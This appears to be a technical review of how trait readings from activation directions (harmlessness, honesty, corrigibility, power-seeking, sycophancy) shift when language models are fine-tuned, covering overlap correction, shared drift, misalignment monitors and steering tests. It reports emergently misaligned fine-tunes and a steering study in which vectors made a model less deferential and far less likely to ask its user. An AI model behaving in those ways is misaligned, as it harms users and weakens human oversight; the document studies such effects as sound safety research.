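Nghiem and colleagues published some of the most detailed measurements of trait shifts, and also tested whether overlap between traits could explain their main result. They trained each of their four models on each of four datasets, using three random seeds. One dataset contained code with deliberate security flaws, another contained harmful medical advice, and a third contained mostly benign requests, plus a few harmful ones that the answers complied with. The fourth was a control dataset of school mathematics problems. All runs used LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. This produced 48 final shifts, each measured on all seven traits.

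### One axis before and after orthogonalization

In a principal component analysis of the 48 sets of readings, the main axis explains 78.6% of the variance. A fine-tune that moves a model along this axis mainly lowers the readings for harmlessness and helpfulness. It also lowers honesty and corrigibility somewhat, and raises power-seeking, confidence and sycophancy.

Overlapping directions could produce such a pattern by themselves, so Nghiem and colleagues repeated the analysis after multiplying each set of readings by G^(−1/2), a symmetric orthogonalization they call Gram-whitening. Unlike whitening by covariance, it adjusts only for the angles between trait directions.

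| Model | Share of main axis, raw readings | Share of main axis, Gram-whitened | 95th percentile for random shifts, raw readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.6% | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.4% | 90.3% | 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.9% | 89.0% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99.6% | 98.3% | 78.0% |
| All four pooled | 78.6% | 56.9% | 54.5% |

Gemma's trait directions overlap more than those of any other model in the table, but the share of its variance explained by one axis hardly fell after correction. This is because its fine-tunes differ almost entirely in how far they moved along a single line. If all of a model's shifts were multiples of one vector, their readings would lie on a straight line. Orthogonalization would turn and stretch that line, but one axis would still explain 100% of the variance. A share that stays high after correction is therefore evidence that the fine-tunes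 moved along a common direction. It does not show which traits make up that direction, because any mixture of the seven could give the same share.

The pooled share fell furthest, probably in part because the four models' main axes differ somewhat. The cosine between each model's axis and the pooled axis is 0.96 for Gemma, 0.91 for Llama, 0.86 for Mistral and 0.81 for Qwen. Each model also has its own Gram matrix, so the correction changes each model's readings differently.

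In other respects the pooled axis is stable. Leaving out any one dataset gives an axis with a cosine of at least 0.989 to the original. Adding runs that updated all the models' weights on datasets with harmful content turned the pooled axis by only 8.5 degrees. But these checks use raw readings on the same trait directions, so any distortion from overlap between those directions would be equally stable.

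### Chance levels for the corrected shares

The chance thresholds in the table's last column come from the random-shift simulation described earlier and apply only to raw readings. Overlap raises the share that random shifts produce, and whitening removes that effect, so the threshold for whitened readings should be lower. Llama's whitened share of 67.2% therefore can't be compared with the 68.1% threshold in the table.

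Nghiem and colleagues do not report a threshold for the whitened readings, although finding it would only require applying G^(−1/2) to the same random shifts. A standard approximation for random matrices suggests that, for 12 random shifts of equal length, the main axis of the whitened readings would explain roughly 36% of the variance on average. Unequal lengths would raise this figure, but 67.2% would probably still be unusually high for random shifts.

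A more serious problem is that the simulation treats a model's 12 fine-tunes as independent, when they come from four datasets, each run with three seeds. Different seeds probably give very similar shifts, since the cosine between seeds was at least 0.973 in the runs that updated all the weights. If the LoRA runs agree as closely, each model has only about four distinct shifts, and the same approximation gives an average share of 50% to 60% for random directions, depending on whether the analysis subtracts the mean first. Llama's whitened share of 67.2% would then be unremarkable. Shares of 89% or more would still be high, though a firm conclusion requires a simulation with the real lengths.

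The same issue affects Nghiem and colleagues' analysis of the full activation shifts, which they did not project onto traits. One axis explains between 36.9% (Mistral) and 77.9% (Gemma) of the variance, compared with a chance threshold of 12.8% to 24.2%. But if four shifts were perpendicular and equal in length, three axes would each explain 33% of the variance once the mean is subtracted, which is close to the Mistral figure.

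Mistral's readings are also much more uniform than the activation shifts they measure. One axis explains 94.4% of the variance in the readings but only 36.9% in the full activations. Most of the difference between Mistral fine-tunes evidently lies outside the seven trait directions.

### A rough correction of the trait profile

Nghiem and colleagues do not report joint-regression coefficients or partial projections, but their published averages allow a rough estimate. The pooled main axis has a weight for each trait, which is the size of that trait's reading when a model moves one unit along the axis. The directions also have known average cosines. Averaged over the four models, the cosine is 0.345 among the four desirable traits, 0.219 among the other three, and −0.343 between the two groups. Using these averages as the entries of the Gram matrix and solving p = Gβ gives the following coefficients:

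| Trait | Raw reading | Approximate coefficient | Range using each model's own average cosines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | −0.60 | −0.50 | −0.58 to −0.45 |
| Helpfulness | −0.52 | −0.37 | −0.45 to −0.34 |
| Honesty | −0.30 | −0.04 | −0.10 to −0.01 |
| Corrigibility | −0.21 | +0.11 | +0.06 to +0.15 |
| Power-seeking | +0.31 | +0.04 | −0.08 to +0.15 |
| Confidence | +0.31 | +0.04 | −0.08 to +0.15 |
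| Sycophancy | +0.21 | −0.08 | −0.22 to +0.06 |

On the raw readings, fine-tuning made the models worse on all seven traits, but after the correction only the falls in harmlessness and helpfulness remain substantial. Overlap with those two directions alone can account for nearly all of the apparent change in honesty, power-seeking and confidence. The movements along the two directions are −0.50 and −0.37, which add up to −0.87. Multiplying this sum by honesty's average cosine with them, 0.345, gives −0.30, which matches the raw honesty reading. For power-seeking and confidence the average cosine is −0.343, which gives +0.30, close to their raw value of +0.31.

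Corrigibility fell by less than overlap predicts, so its coefficient is positive. This does not show that the models became more corrigible, because the calculation crudely replaces every cosine with a group average. The true cosine between corrigibility and power-seeking could be well above average in size, since their extraction prompts overlap. The pooled axis also does not belong to any single model. The calculation does show that overlaps of the size Nghiem and colleagues measured can change the description of a fine-tune from seven changes to two.

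Even those two changes could come from movement along a single direction missing from the panel, such as one for behaving like a conventional assistant.

### Equal movement, different behaviour

A model's position on the main axis does not determine how it behaves. Two Llama fine-tunes moved almost equally far along it, about 0.49 in Nghiem and colleagues' scaled units. The one trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time, and the one trained on subtly wrong professional advice did so 29.2% of the time. GPT-4o scored the answers to 72 open-ended questions for alignment, and answers below 30 out of 100 counted as misaligned.

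The two models had different profiles across the seven traits, so the full set of readings contains information that the main axis does not capture. But these readings are raw, so a single extra movement in the activations could change several of them at once. A joint regression on the difference between the two models' activation shifts would be more informative, because any movement the models share would cancel before the regression divides the remaining difference among the traits.

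A better-controlled comparison uses a dataset of first-person stories that endorse recklessness in extreme sports. For each prompt, GPT-4o wrote a safety-conscious alternative to the reckless story. Nghiem and colleagues trained each model on either 1,000 reckless stories or their 1,000 safe alternatives, again with three seeds.

| Model | Misaligned answers, reckless stories | Misaligned answers, safe stories | Size of safe shift relative to reckless shift |
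|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 26.4% | 0.0% | about 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.2% | 0.0% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.4% | 0.5% | 65% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.7% | 0.0% | about 31% |

The size of each shift is the length of its seven-trait profile. In Llama, training on harmless stories moved the readings nearly three quarters as far as training on reckless ones, and both moved them along the main axis. If the two shifts point in exactly the same direction, only 28% of the reckless model's movement is due to recklessness, and the rest comes from training on any sports stories. Reporting the reckless model's raw readings as effects of harmful training would then overstate those effects more than threefold.

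Nghiem and colleagues' misalignment monitor mostly handled this correctly. For Llama, it predicted a misalignment rate of 16.3% after the reckless stories and 3.4% after the safe ones. Across all checkpoints in this experiment, it missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones (those with a misalignment rate above 6%) and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the others.

Longer harmless training can also move a model far along the main axis. Misalignment stayed below 6% throughout 626 steps of training on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, but an alarm based only on distance along that axis flagged about 69% of the checkpoints.

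### Why good detection does not identify the trait

Nghiem and colleagues tested whether a panel of seven traits predicts misalignment better than a single evil direction. They rebuilt the evil vector with the prompts and filters of Chen and colleagues, then trained the same kinds of model to predict misalignment from either the evil reading or the seven readings. They evaluated these predictors on 468 checkpoints from datasets that the predictors had not been trained on. The AUROC in the next table is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous checkpoint gets a higher predicted misalignment rate than a randomly chosen safe one.

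| Predictor | AUROC, evil direction | AUROC, seven traits | Dangerous missed / safe flagged, evil direction | Dangerous missed / safe flagged, seven traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.939 | 0.936 | 3.7% / 25.5% | 16.6% / 21.1% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.906 | 0.983 | 16.6% / 8.4% | 2.3% / 11.6% |
| Random forest | 0.932 | 0.989 | 14.7% / 8.4% | 1.8% / 2.0% |

With ridge regression, which is linear, the seven traits ranked checkpoints no better than the evil direction alone. Their advantage appears only with gradient boosting and random forests, which combine many decision trees and so can respond to thresholds and to particular combinations of readings. The paper's main comparison is between the evil direction with ridge regression and the seven traits with a random forest, so it mixes the effect of the traits with the effect of the predictor. The evil vector and the seven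 trait directions also come from different token positions.

Correcting for overlap would not improve a linear detector in any case. If a detector multiplies the raw readings by weights w, then

w · p = w · Gβ = (Gw) · β

so a detector that uses the corrected coefficients with weights Gw makes exactly the same predictions. Fitting either version without a penalty gives the same result. With ridge regression the predictions can differ, because the penalty falls on different weights, and a random forest can differ because each split uses one reading at a time. But if the Gram matrix has an inverse, the raw readings and the corrected coefficients contain the same information. High detection accuracy is therefore no evidence that the trait labels are right.

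In the rough correction above, the main axis involves almost no movement along honesty. Even so, a random forest that used only the honesty reading missed 6 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints, compared with 4 when it used all seven traits. Overlap can explain this result. If harmlessness falls, overlap lowers the honesty reading in proportion, and a detector can use that fall to identify dangerous checkpoints even if honesty has not separately changed. The result therefore doesn't show that dishonesty is central to misalignment.

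Trait importance is no more reliable as a guide. Nghiem and colleagues removed one trait at a time and measured how much worse the detector became. Honesty was the most important trait in Mistral but ranked sixth of seven in Llama and Qwen. Harmlessness came first in Llama and helpfulness in Qwen. The researchers left Gemma out of the comparison because its detector was already near the maximum. The median rank correlation between the other models was 0.04, so the order in one model barely predicts the order in another.

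These rankings may be weak evidence of how the models' traits differ. When directions overlap, removing one has little effect if the others can replace its reading. A trait can therefore change a lot and still appear unimportant, or appear important because no other trait on the panel duplicates it.

The traits as a group do matter for detection. Nghiem and colleagues also tried seven directions for qualities such as formality, humour and creativity. With a random forest, these missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, while seven random directions missed 43.9%. The random directions still caught more than half, presumably because they reflect how far a model moved overall.

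### Drift that fine-tunes have in common

Correcting for overlap between traits does not remove movement that every fine-tune causes. An appendix to *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* measures how large this shared drift can be. The researchers fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each to express a different trait, and averaged each copy's shift in layer 31 activations over 50 neutral prompts. They compared the shifts with one another, without projecting them onto trait directions.

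All 276 pairwise cosines between the fine-tunes' shifts were positive, from 0.09 to 0.84, even for traits that had behaved as opposites in the same project's tests, such as self-preservation and effort. About 52% of each shift's length lay along one shared axis. If two shifts each have 52% of their length in the same direction along that axis and are otherwise perpendicular, their cosine is 0.52 × 0.52 ≈ 0.27. So two fine-tunes can have a moderate positive cosine even when their target traits are not similar.

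Shared drift produces false trait readings in much the same way as overlap does. If the shared axis has a cosine of 0.3 with the evil direction, a fine-tune with a shift of length 10 would have an evil reading of about 1.6 from shared drift alone, even if it was meant to make the model care more about animals. The same contribution would appear in all 24 models. Orthogonalizing evil against sycophancy would not remove it unless the drift lay along the sycophancy direction.

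The researchers then projected the shared axis out of all 24 shifts. They expected traits with opposite behaviours to then point in opposite directions, but these pairs were no more opposed than random pairs (permutation p = 0.68). The comparison with random pairs matters because removing what a group of vectors has in common pushes some cosines below zero anyway. For 24 shifts of similar length, subtracting the average would give a mean cosine of about −0.04.

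This is a reason not to assume that opposite behaviour produces opposite movement in activation space, but the evidence is limited. The experiment used an earlier version of the dataset and one seed per trait, and its opposites were pairs of different traits, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources. A stronger test would train one model to be high and another to be low on the same trait, using data in the same style. Half the difference between their shifts, (Δ(high) − Δ(low)) / 2, would cancel any shift the two training runs share.

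*A balloon effect* (2026), which studies how traits leave traces in seemingly unrelated data such as lists of numbers, also finds a large shared component. A component common to all traits made up 77% to 95% of the reproducible trait shift, and the rest was specific to a trait. These figures are not directly comparable with the 52% above because the setting differs from ordinary fine-tuning. They may also use a different measure, which would matter because 52% of a vector's length is only 27% of its squared length.

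In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), models trained on number sequences from a teacher with a given trait moved steadily towards that teacher's trait vector. A control model, trained on numbers from a teacher with no trait instruction, still had a similarity of about 0.1 to the trait vectors. The baseline for a trait reading should therefore be the reading from a neutral fine-tune, which may not be zero.

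In some emergently misaligned models, dozens of role directions also shift together, and a single vector describes most of their movement. A similar common shift appears in a narrow fine-tune that leaves the model aligned, so a large common shift is not by itself a sign of misalignment.

Even harmful fine-tunes may share only part of their drift. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) derived persona directions from Qwen2.5 models trained on different kinds of harmful data. The directions from insecure code and bad medical advice did not lie on one axis, and the paper describes their shared component as partial and dependent on the metric. How much drift a researcher counts as shared may therefore depend on whether they whiten the activations.

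### Subtracting drift or projecting it out

Researchers can remove shared drift by subtracting the shift of a control fine-tune or by projecting out the whole axis along which the control moved, and the two methods can give very different results. Suppose harmless control training moves a model 4 units along an axis, and harmful training moves it 6 units along the same axis and 3 units at right angles to it. Subtraction leaves 2 units along the axis and 3 at right angles. Projection leaves only the 3 units at right angles, because it treats all movement along the axis as shared drift.

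In the Llama and Gemma models, projecting out the main axis would discard most of what distinguishes a harmful fine-tune from a harmless one. The readings in both models had a cosine of about 0.98 with that axis for nearly every dataset, harmful or not. Training on mathematics and training on harmful medical advice moved the models in the same direction, but by different distances. A vector with a cosine of 0.98 to an axis keeps only about 20% of its length, or 4% of its squared length, after the axis is projected out.

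Subtraction keeps that difference, but it needs a control that resembles the harmful data in everything except the harm. The safe sports stories come close because they are responses to the same prompts. Mathematics problems are a poorer control for medical advice, since the answers differ in topic, length and style. Training on mathematics was also not reliably harmless, and nine of the Mistral checkpoints trained on it had a misalignment rate above 6%.

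### Comparing rankings before and after correction

No published study appears to rank the traits of the same fine-tunes before and after correcting for overlap. Nghiem and colleagues correct the readings but report only how much variance one axis explains. The appendix on the 24 Qwen fine-tunes compares them with one another after removing shared drift, but does not list which traits moved most in each. It is therefore unknown how often the correction changes the apparent result in real models.

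Existing profiles would suit such a test. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) measures fine-tuned models along directions for evil, sycophancy, hallucination, optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour. Evil, impoliteness and apathy seem likely to overlap, so a correction could change their order. The paper cautions that its named directions are operational readouts, not independent psychological assessments.

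The same paper also shows why a comparison must keep the measurement method fixed. It usually runs the responses of both the original and the fine-tuned model through the original model, so any difference comes from the text. Measured this way, one fine-tune moved by about −0.06 standard deviations along a direction for the default assistant role. When the fine-tuned checkpoint processed the text instead, the shift was about −0.63. A tenfold difference caused by the choice of model could easily hide the effect of correcting for overlap.

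Researchers could compare the corrections directly by fine-tuning on several datasets, with several seeds and a matched harmless control for each. They would save the full activation shift from every run, then calculate raw projections, partial projections and joint-regression coefficients both before and after subtracting the control's shift. This would separate the effect of overlap between traits from the effect of shared drift.

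The simplest outcome to report is how often the correction changes which trait ranks first. The number of sign changes also matters, because a sign change turns "more sycophantic" into "less sycophantic". This count should include only traits whose intervals exclude zero both before and after the correction, since small readings that fluctuate around zero would otherwise inflate it.

The rank correlation between the raw readings and the coefficients depends on how researchers rank the traits. In the rough correction of Nghiem and colleagues' main axis, the correlation is only 0.31 when traits are ranked by the size of the change, but 0.89 when they are ranked by how far they moved towards the undesirable pole, with movement in the desirable direction counted as negative. The correction therefore appears to reshuffle the traits under the first rule but hardly matter under the second. Researchers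 should choose the ranking rule in advance or report both figures.

Rank correlations also need a benchmark, because noise alone can reorder seven traits. A natural benchmark is the correlation between raw rankings from different seeds on the same data. If two seeds typically correlate at 0.9, a correlation of 0.89 between raw and corrected rankings means that the correction changes the ranking about as much as a new seed does. If seeds typically correlate at 0.99, a correlation of 0.89 means that the correction changes the ranking more than seed noise would explain.

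Three seeds per dataset would be too few for useful intervals. With three runs, a standard 95% interval for the mean extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side, but with ten runs it extends only about 0.7. The researchers should calculate the difference between the raw and corrected values within each run, then find the interval for that difference across runs. Both values come from the same shift, so much of the variation between seeds affects both and would cancel. The extraction prompts also need resampling, because extra seeds do not reveal errors in the trait directions.

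## Testing an attribution by steering

Orthogonalization, partial projections and joint regression all work with the lengths and angles of vectors at a single layer. The model's output also depends on how later layers use the activations. If later layers turn movement along the evil direction into flattery as well as cruelty, a correction that attributes the whole movement to evil will miss its effect on flattery, even though it describes the activations correctly. Steering experiments can test for this effect by moving activations along the evil direction and measuring flattery in the output.

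### Patterns and filters

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they try to interpret the weights of classifiers trained on brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) applies the distinction between patterns and filters to such data. The pattern gives a signal's strength in each measurement channel, and the filter gives the weights that best recover that signal.

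In the simplest example, one channel records the signal plus a heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the filter is (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0), because the second channel contains none of the signal.

The next example adds random noise. The average recording is (1.5, 0) in one condition and (−1.5, 0) in the other, so the pattern is again (1, 0). The noise has a variance of 1.02 in the first channel and 0.15 in the second, with a covariance of −0.30. The first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition, and the second has almost none. The best linear classifier has weights of (1, 2), and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the condition. It gives the uninformative channel twice the weight because noise that raises the first channel tends to lower the second, so the weighted sum cancels part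 of the noise.

Multiplying a filter by the covariance matrix of the data gives the pattern, a = Σw, a conversion that *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies to brain-connectivity classifiers. Here the variance of the first channel over both conditions is 1.02 + 1.5² = 3.27, so

a = (3.27 × 1 − 0.30 × 2, −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2) = (2.67, 0)

which points along (1, 0), as it should.

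A trait direction computed as a difference of means is a pattern, and steering along it reproduces the average difference between the two sets of prompts. The filter is 63 degrees away from it in this example, and steering along the filter would mostly change the channel in which the conditions don't differ.

We can't tell from either vector how the later layers respond. Those layers might combine activations as a filter does, cancelling the evil trait's contribution to the sycophancy direction, or they might respond to any movement along that direction, regardless of its source.

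### When overlap itself changes behaviour

Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, assume that any movement along a trait direction counts. For a small push δ, they take a trait's score g to change as

g(h + δ) ≈ g(h) + a (δ · v)

where v is the trait direction and a is a positive constant. Movement along evil then raises sycophancy whenever the two directions have a positive cosine. This is a premise of their theory, which they do not test separately.

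In the worked case, the cosine is 0.6, the raw readings are 10 for evil and 8 for sycophancy, and the regression coefficients are 8.1 and 3.1. If the assumption holds, sycophantic behaviour rises in proportion to the raw reading of 8, and 4.9 of those 8 units come from movement along evil. Predicting behaviour from the coefficient of 3.1 would then miss more than half of the change. But if the later layers cancel the overlap, 3.1 is the better predictor and the raw reading is too high.

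### The test step by step

To find out which description fits, a researcher can split the sycophancy direction into its shared part and the residual direction that partial projection uses. If evil is the only other trait,

v(sycophancy) = 0.6 v(evil) + 0.8 q

The shared part points along the evil direction, and q is the residual direction. In a larger panel, the shared part would mix several traits.

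The researcher then scales both parts to length 1 and steers the original model with each at the same strength. A judge scores the responses on every trait in the panel, and the researcher records the changes from the unsteered model in a table with one row per steering direction and one column per trait. The next table shows the changes expected from 10 units of steering, assuming that 10 units along a trait's own direction raise that trait's score by 10.

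| Steering direction | Overlap affects behaviour: evil | Overlap affects behaviour: sycophancy | Later layers cancel overlap: evil | Later layers cancel overlap: sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil (the shared part) | 10 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Sycophancy | 6 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Residual q | 0 | 8 | −7.5 | 12.5 |

If overlap affects behaviour, the rows for the two original directions reproduce the Gram matrix. If the later layers cancel the overlap, the cross-effects in those rows are zero, and steering with the residual makes the model less evil because the residual is the sycophancy direction minus some of the evil direction. Real results could fall between these extremes or match neither.

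The table also needs rows for random directions, since a large enough push in any direction can change the scores. A weak effect from the residual is hard to interpret without this baseline, given that Bhandari and colleagues found steering much weaker after strict orthogonalization. The original directions also have to steer reliably. The ones that Nghiem and colleagues extracted from Mistral barely steered it, so a table for that model would be mostly noise.

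The last step uses the fine-tuned model. In the worked case, the part of its shift that the panel explains is 10 units along evil plus 2.5 units along q. The researcher subtracts one of these two components at the chosen layer while the model generates text, then checks which behaviour returns to its level before fine-tuning.

| Part subtracted | Overlap affects behaviour: evil | Overlap affects behaviour: sycophancy | Later layers cancel overlap: evil | Later layers cancel overlap: sycophancy |
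|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | 8.1 | 3.1 |
| 10 units along evil | 0 | 2 | −1.9 | 3.1 |
| 2.5 units along q | 10 | 6 | 10 | 0 |

Subtracting the evil part of the shift removes most of the sycophancy in one case and none of it in the other. For comparison, the researcher should also subtract the entire shift. The behaviour may persist even then, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights of later layers too. If it does persist, no experiment at this layer can settle the attribution. Subtracting only the part of the shift outside the panel would show whether an unlisted direction is responsible.

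Several groups have published the early steps, steering with one direction at a time and scoring several traits, and some have steered with orthogonalized directions. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) come closest to the split in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, where they divide each steering direction into a part along a sycophancy direction and a residual. Their released code can steer with either part, but they leave those runs out of the main analysis, partly because the Gemma runs with residuals alone used only one test seed. They also note that attributing the effect to either part would require matched strengths. Subtracting each part from a fine-tune's shift and scoring the whole panel appears to be only a proposal so far.

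### Measured cross-effects

When Feng and colleagues steered with their nervous vector at strength 2, carelessness rose by only 15 points, even though the nervous and careless vectors have a cosine of 0.60. The best comparison for testing whether this overlap matters is the careless vector, which raised carelessness by 81 points at strength 1. If the two vectors are about equally long, the nervous vector moved the activations 1.2 times as far along the careless direction as the careless vector did, so if overlap mattered, it should have raised carelessness at least as much.

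For this pair, the later layers seem to cancel most of the overlap, which favours the corrected reading over the raw one. This conclusion would be weaker if the nervous vector were much shorter than the careless one. Ma and colleagues' assumption also applies only to small pushes, and the ones used here may be too large.

The cross-effects were also additive in the one combination that Feng and colleagues report in full. At strength 1, the inventive vector raised carelessness by 0.7 points and the nervous vector raised it by 7.7. Applied together, they raised it by 8.4, the sum of the two.

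In another experiment, they held the outgoing vector at strength 1 and varied the compassionate vector from −1 to 2. Agreeableness rose from 85 to 98, while extraversion rose only from 84 to 86. They call this evidence of causal independence, but agreeableness was already at 91 without the compassionate vector, so steering had little room to change it. The small change in extraversion would be stronger evidence if agreeableness had changed more.

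A trait's score can also stay unchanged because safety training suppresses the trait. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026), gpt-oss-20b refused to produce the evil examples needed to extract a direction. When the researchers added a direction taken from a fine-tuned variant to the original model, its evil score reached about 62 out of 100. A zero in a cross-effect table may therefore mean that the vector used could not bring out the trait.

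*Behavioral Steering* gives a very different result from the nervous and careless pair. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), five vectors for different traits all mainly increased autonomy and reduced deference, including the vector named for deference. Differences appeared in the tools the model used:

| Steering vector | Asks the user | Searches the web | Runs code | Total tool calls |
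|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 22% | 0% | 67 |
| Autonomy | 5% | 44% | 48% | 111 |
| Tool use | 6% | 88% | 5% | 213 |
| Deference | 16% | 63% | 15% | 87 |

The tool counts differ between these vectors, which would have looked nearly interchangeable if the panel had scored only autonomy and deference. Whether two directions seem to do the same thing therefore depends partly on which behaviours the researcher scores.

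### Role directions that reduce sycophancy

Kelkar and colleagues tested whether steering with directions that overlap little can have the same effect. They built a sycophancy direction from about 2,000 two-choice questions by taking the mean difference between activations on sycophantic and honest answers. They compared it with directions for roles such as Skeptic and Judge, which other researchers had already extracted without sycophancy data. At the steering layer, the absolute cosine similarity between each role direction and the sycophancy direction was below 0.17.

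The test used philosophy questions in which the user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers. The main measure is the log probability of the answer that agrees with the user minus that of the other answer. The table also gives the percentage-point change in how often the model agreed with the user.

| Direction | Gemma 2 27B: log probability | Gemma 2 27B: agreement | Qwen 3 32B: log probability | Qwen 3 32B: agreement |
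|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, steered away from | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Ten random directions, average | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

On the main measure, the three roles averaged 68% of the sycophancy direction's effect in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. On the second measure, the order of the models was reversed, with about 103% in Gemma and 62% in Qwen.

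The small overlap can't explain these results. In Gemma, the role directions have zero or slightly positive cosines with the sycophancy direction, so steering towards them should leave sycophancy unchanged or raise it a little, but it fell. In Qwen, the cosines are negative, but their magnitude is at most about 0.11, which would account for only about a tenth of the reduction.

Fine-tuning that makes Gemma more sceptical could also make it much less sycophantic, even if its raw sycophancy reading stays flat or rises. When the two directions overlap little, a change along one has little effect on the reading along the other, but their effects on behaviour may still depend on each other.

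High overlap between two directions also doesn't reliably mean that steering along them will have similar effects. In Gemma, the Judge direction has a cosine of 0.65 with the Peacekeeper direction, higher than with either Skeptic or Devil's Advocate. Yet steering towards Judge lowered the log-probability measure by 0.56, while steering towards Peacekeeper at the same strength lowered it by only 0.05.

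The evidence from Gemma is much stronger than from Qwen. In Gemma, steering with the three roles reduced sycophancy by 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations more than the average random direction did. In Qwen, random directions also reduced sycophancy, by amounts that varied widely, so the roles were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average. The purpose-built direction did no better against random directions at its own setting.

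The low overlap may also come partly from the extraction methods, since the choice of method strongly affected the directions that Moskvoretskii and colleagues found. The sycophancy direction uses the last prompt token of two-choice questions, whereas the role directions use whole responses. Kelkar and colleagues did not test the persona vectors of Chen and colleagues, which also use responses and might overlap more with the role directions.

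### Directions that steer alike

Even a successful steering experiment does not show that a direction is the only one for its trait. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, base their argument on the Jacobian, a matrix J that gives the change in each output score per unit of movement along each activation coordinate. For small pushes, steering with v changes the output scores by Jv. If some other vector v₀ has no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

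J(v + v₀) = Jv

and steering with v + v₀ gives the same output as steering with v. Any multiple of v₀ would do, so infinitely many directions are equivalent.

Two directions can pass the same steering test but give different measurements. Let v be a direction that steers the trait and v₀ a perpendicular direction that has no effect on behaviour, both of length 1. Steering along v or v + v₀ would pass the same test. Now suppose that fine-tuning moves a model 10 units along v₀, which leaves its behaviour unchanged. The measured shift is 0 along v but 7.1 along v + v₀ (scaled to length 1), so using v + v₀ would lead us to conclude wrongly that the trait had changed.

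It is less clear how common such directions are in real models. The Jacobian changes from prompt to prompt, so v₀ would need to have no effect on any prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that 86% to 94% of the activation space is inert, but they base this on how activations vary over 200 prompts. Those activations can vary along at most 199 axes, even if the later layers would respond to movement along others.

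The paper's main experiment added random perpendicular vectors to the steering vectors for five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Automatic classifiers scored the generated text. The additions changed the trait scores by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the 0.2 that the paper treats as negligible. But the added vectors have length 1, and the paper's formula does not scale the steering vectors to that length, so the additions may have been small by comparison.

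A second experiment matched the lengths and measured next-token scores directly. In Qwen, adding the perpendicular vector clearly affected the output, changing these scores by 41 to 118 units depending on the trait, compared with 44 to 113 for steering itself.

The paper emphasises that replacing the steering vector with a random one changed the scores even more. In Qwen, the smaller change was 0.67 to 0.73 times the larger. Geometry alone would give a ratio of about 0.71, because the distance between two perpendicular vectors of equal length is √2 times their length, so the ratio is not evidence of an inert space. A more modest conclusion is that a random addition can change what a model writes without much changing how formal or truthful it is. We can infer little from this about the effect of adding another trait's direction, which is far from random.

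They also compared each steering vector with the direction along which activations varied most. For sentiment in Llama, the two had a cosine of −0.54, but the resulting scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. This is strong evidence against a unique direction only if both vectors steer strongly. Two weak vectors would also produce similar scores, so the comparison also needs the difference between each vector and no steering. Frising and Balcells found that directions of maximum variance did not work for steering personality.

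### Traits in combination

Fine-tuning usually moves a model along several trait directions at once, so cross-effects measured one direction at a time are useful only if they also hold when directions are combined. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of 19 traits, adding both vectors at the highest strength they had tested. They called a pair constructive if both traits scored at least 50 out of 100 and neither fell more than 20 points below its score when steered alone. They called it dominant if only one trait fell by more than 20 points, and destructive if both did.

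The results depended on whether the model already expressed the traits without steering:

| Pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both traits already expressed | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One already expressed | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Neither already expressed | 35 | 45 | 40 |

One trait can therefore suppress another's behaviour even though the activations have moved along both directions. A fine-tuned model could have high corrected readings for two traits but show only one of them in its behaviour.

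We can't tell from these pairs whether overlap causes the interference. Two perpendicular vectors together give a push about 1.4 times as long as either alone, and two that nearly coincide give a push almost twice as long. Some pairs may be destructive only because their combined push is too strong. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run random vectors of matched length. Pairing each trait vector with a random one would show how much of the loss comes from the larger push.

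The cosines between the 19 directions would allow a further test. Ma and colleagues use their assumption to show that two traits can both appear at a suitable strength if their cosine is zero or more, but not if it is negative. If overlap determines how traits combine, the destructive pairs should mostly have negative cosines. If they don't, the interference must come from something in the later layers that the Gram matrix does not capture.

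## Comparing activation shifts with judged behaviour

A researcher who finds higher evil and sycophancy readings after fine-tuning can check them by having a judge score the model's responses for both traits. Higher scores for both don't necessarily mean that both traits changed, because judged scores can overlap just as activation readings can.

Suppose a user asks for help taking revenge on a colleague. A model that starts to praise the user's judgement and supply a plan has become both more flattering and more harmful. If it starts to supply the plan without praise, it has only become more harmful, but a judge may still raise its sycophancy score because it went along with the user, so one change in behaviour would raise both scores.

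### Overlap in judged scores

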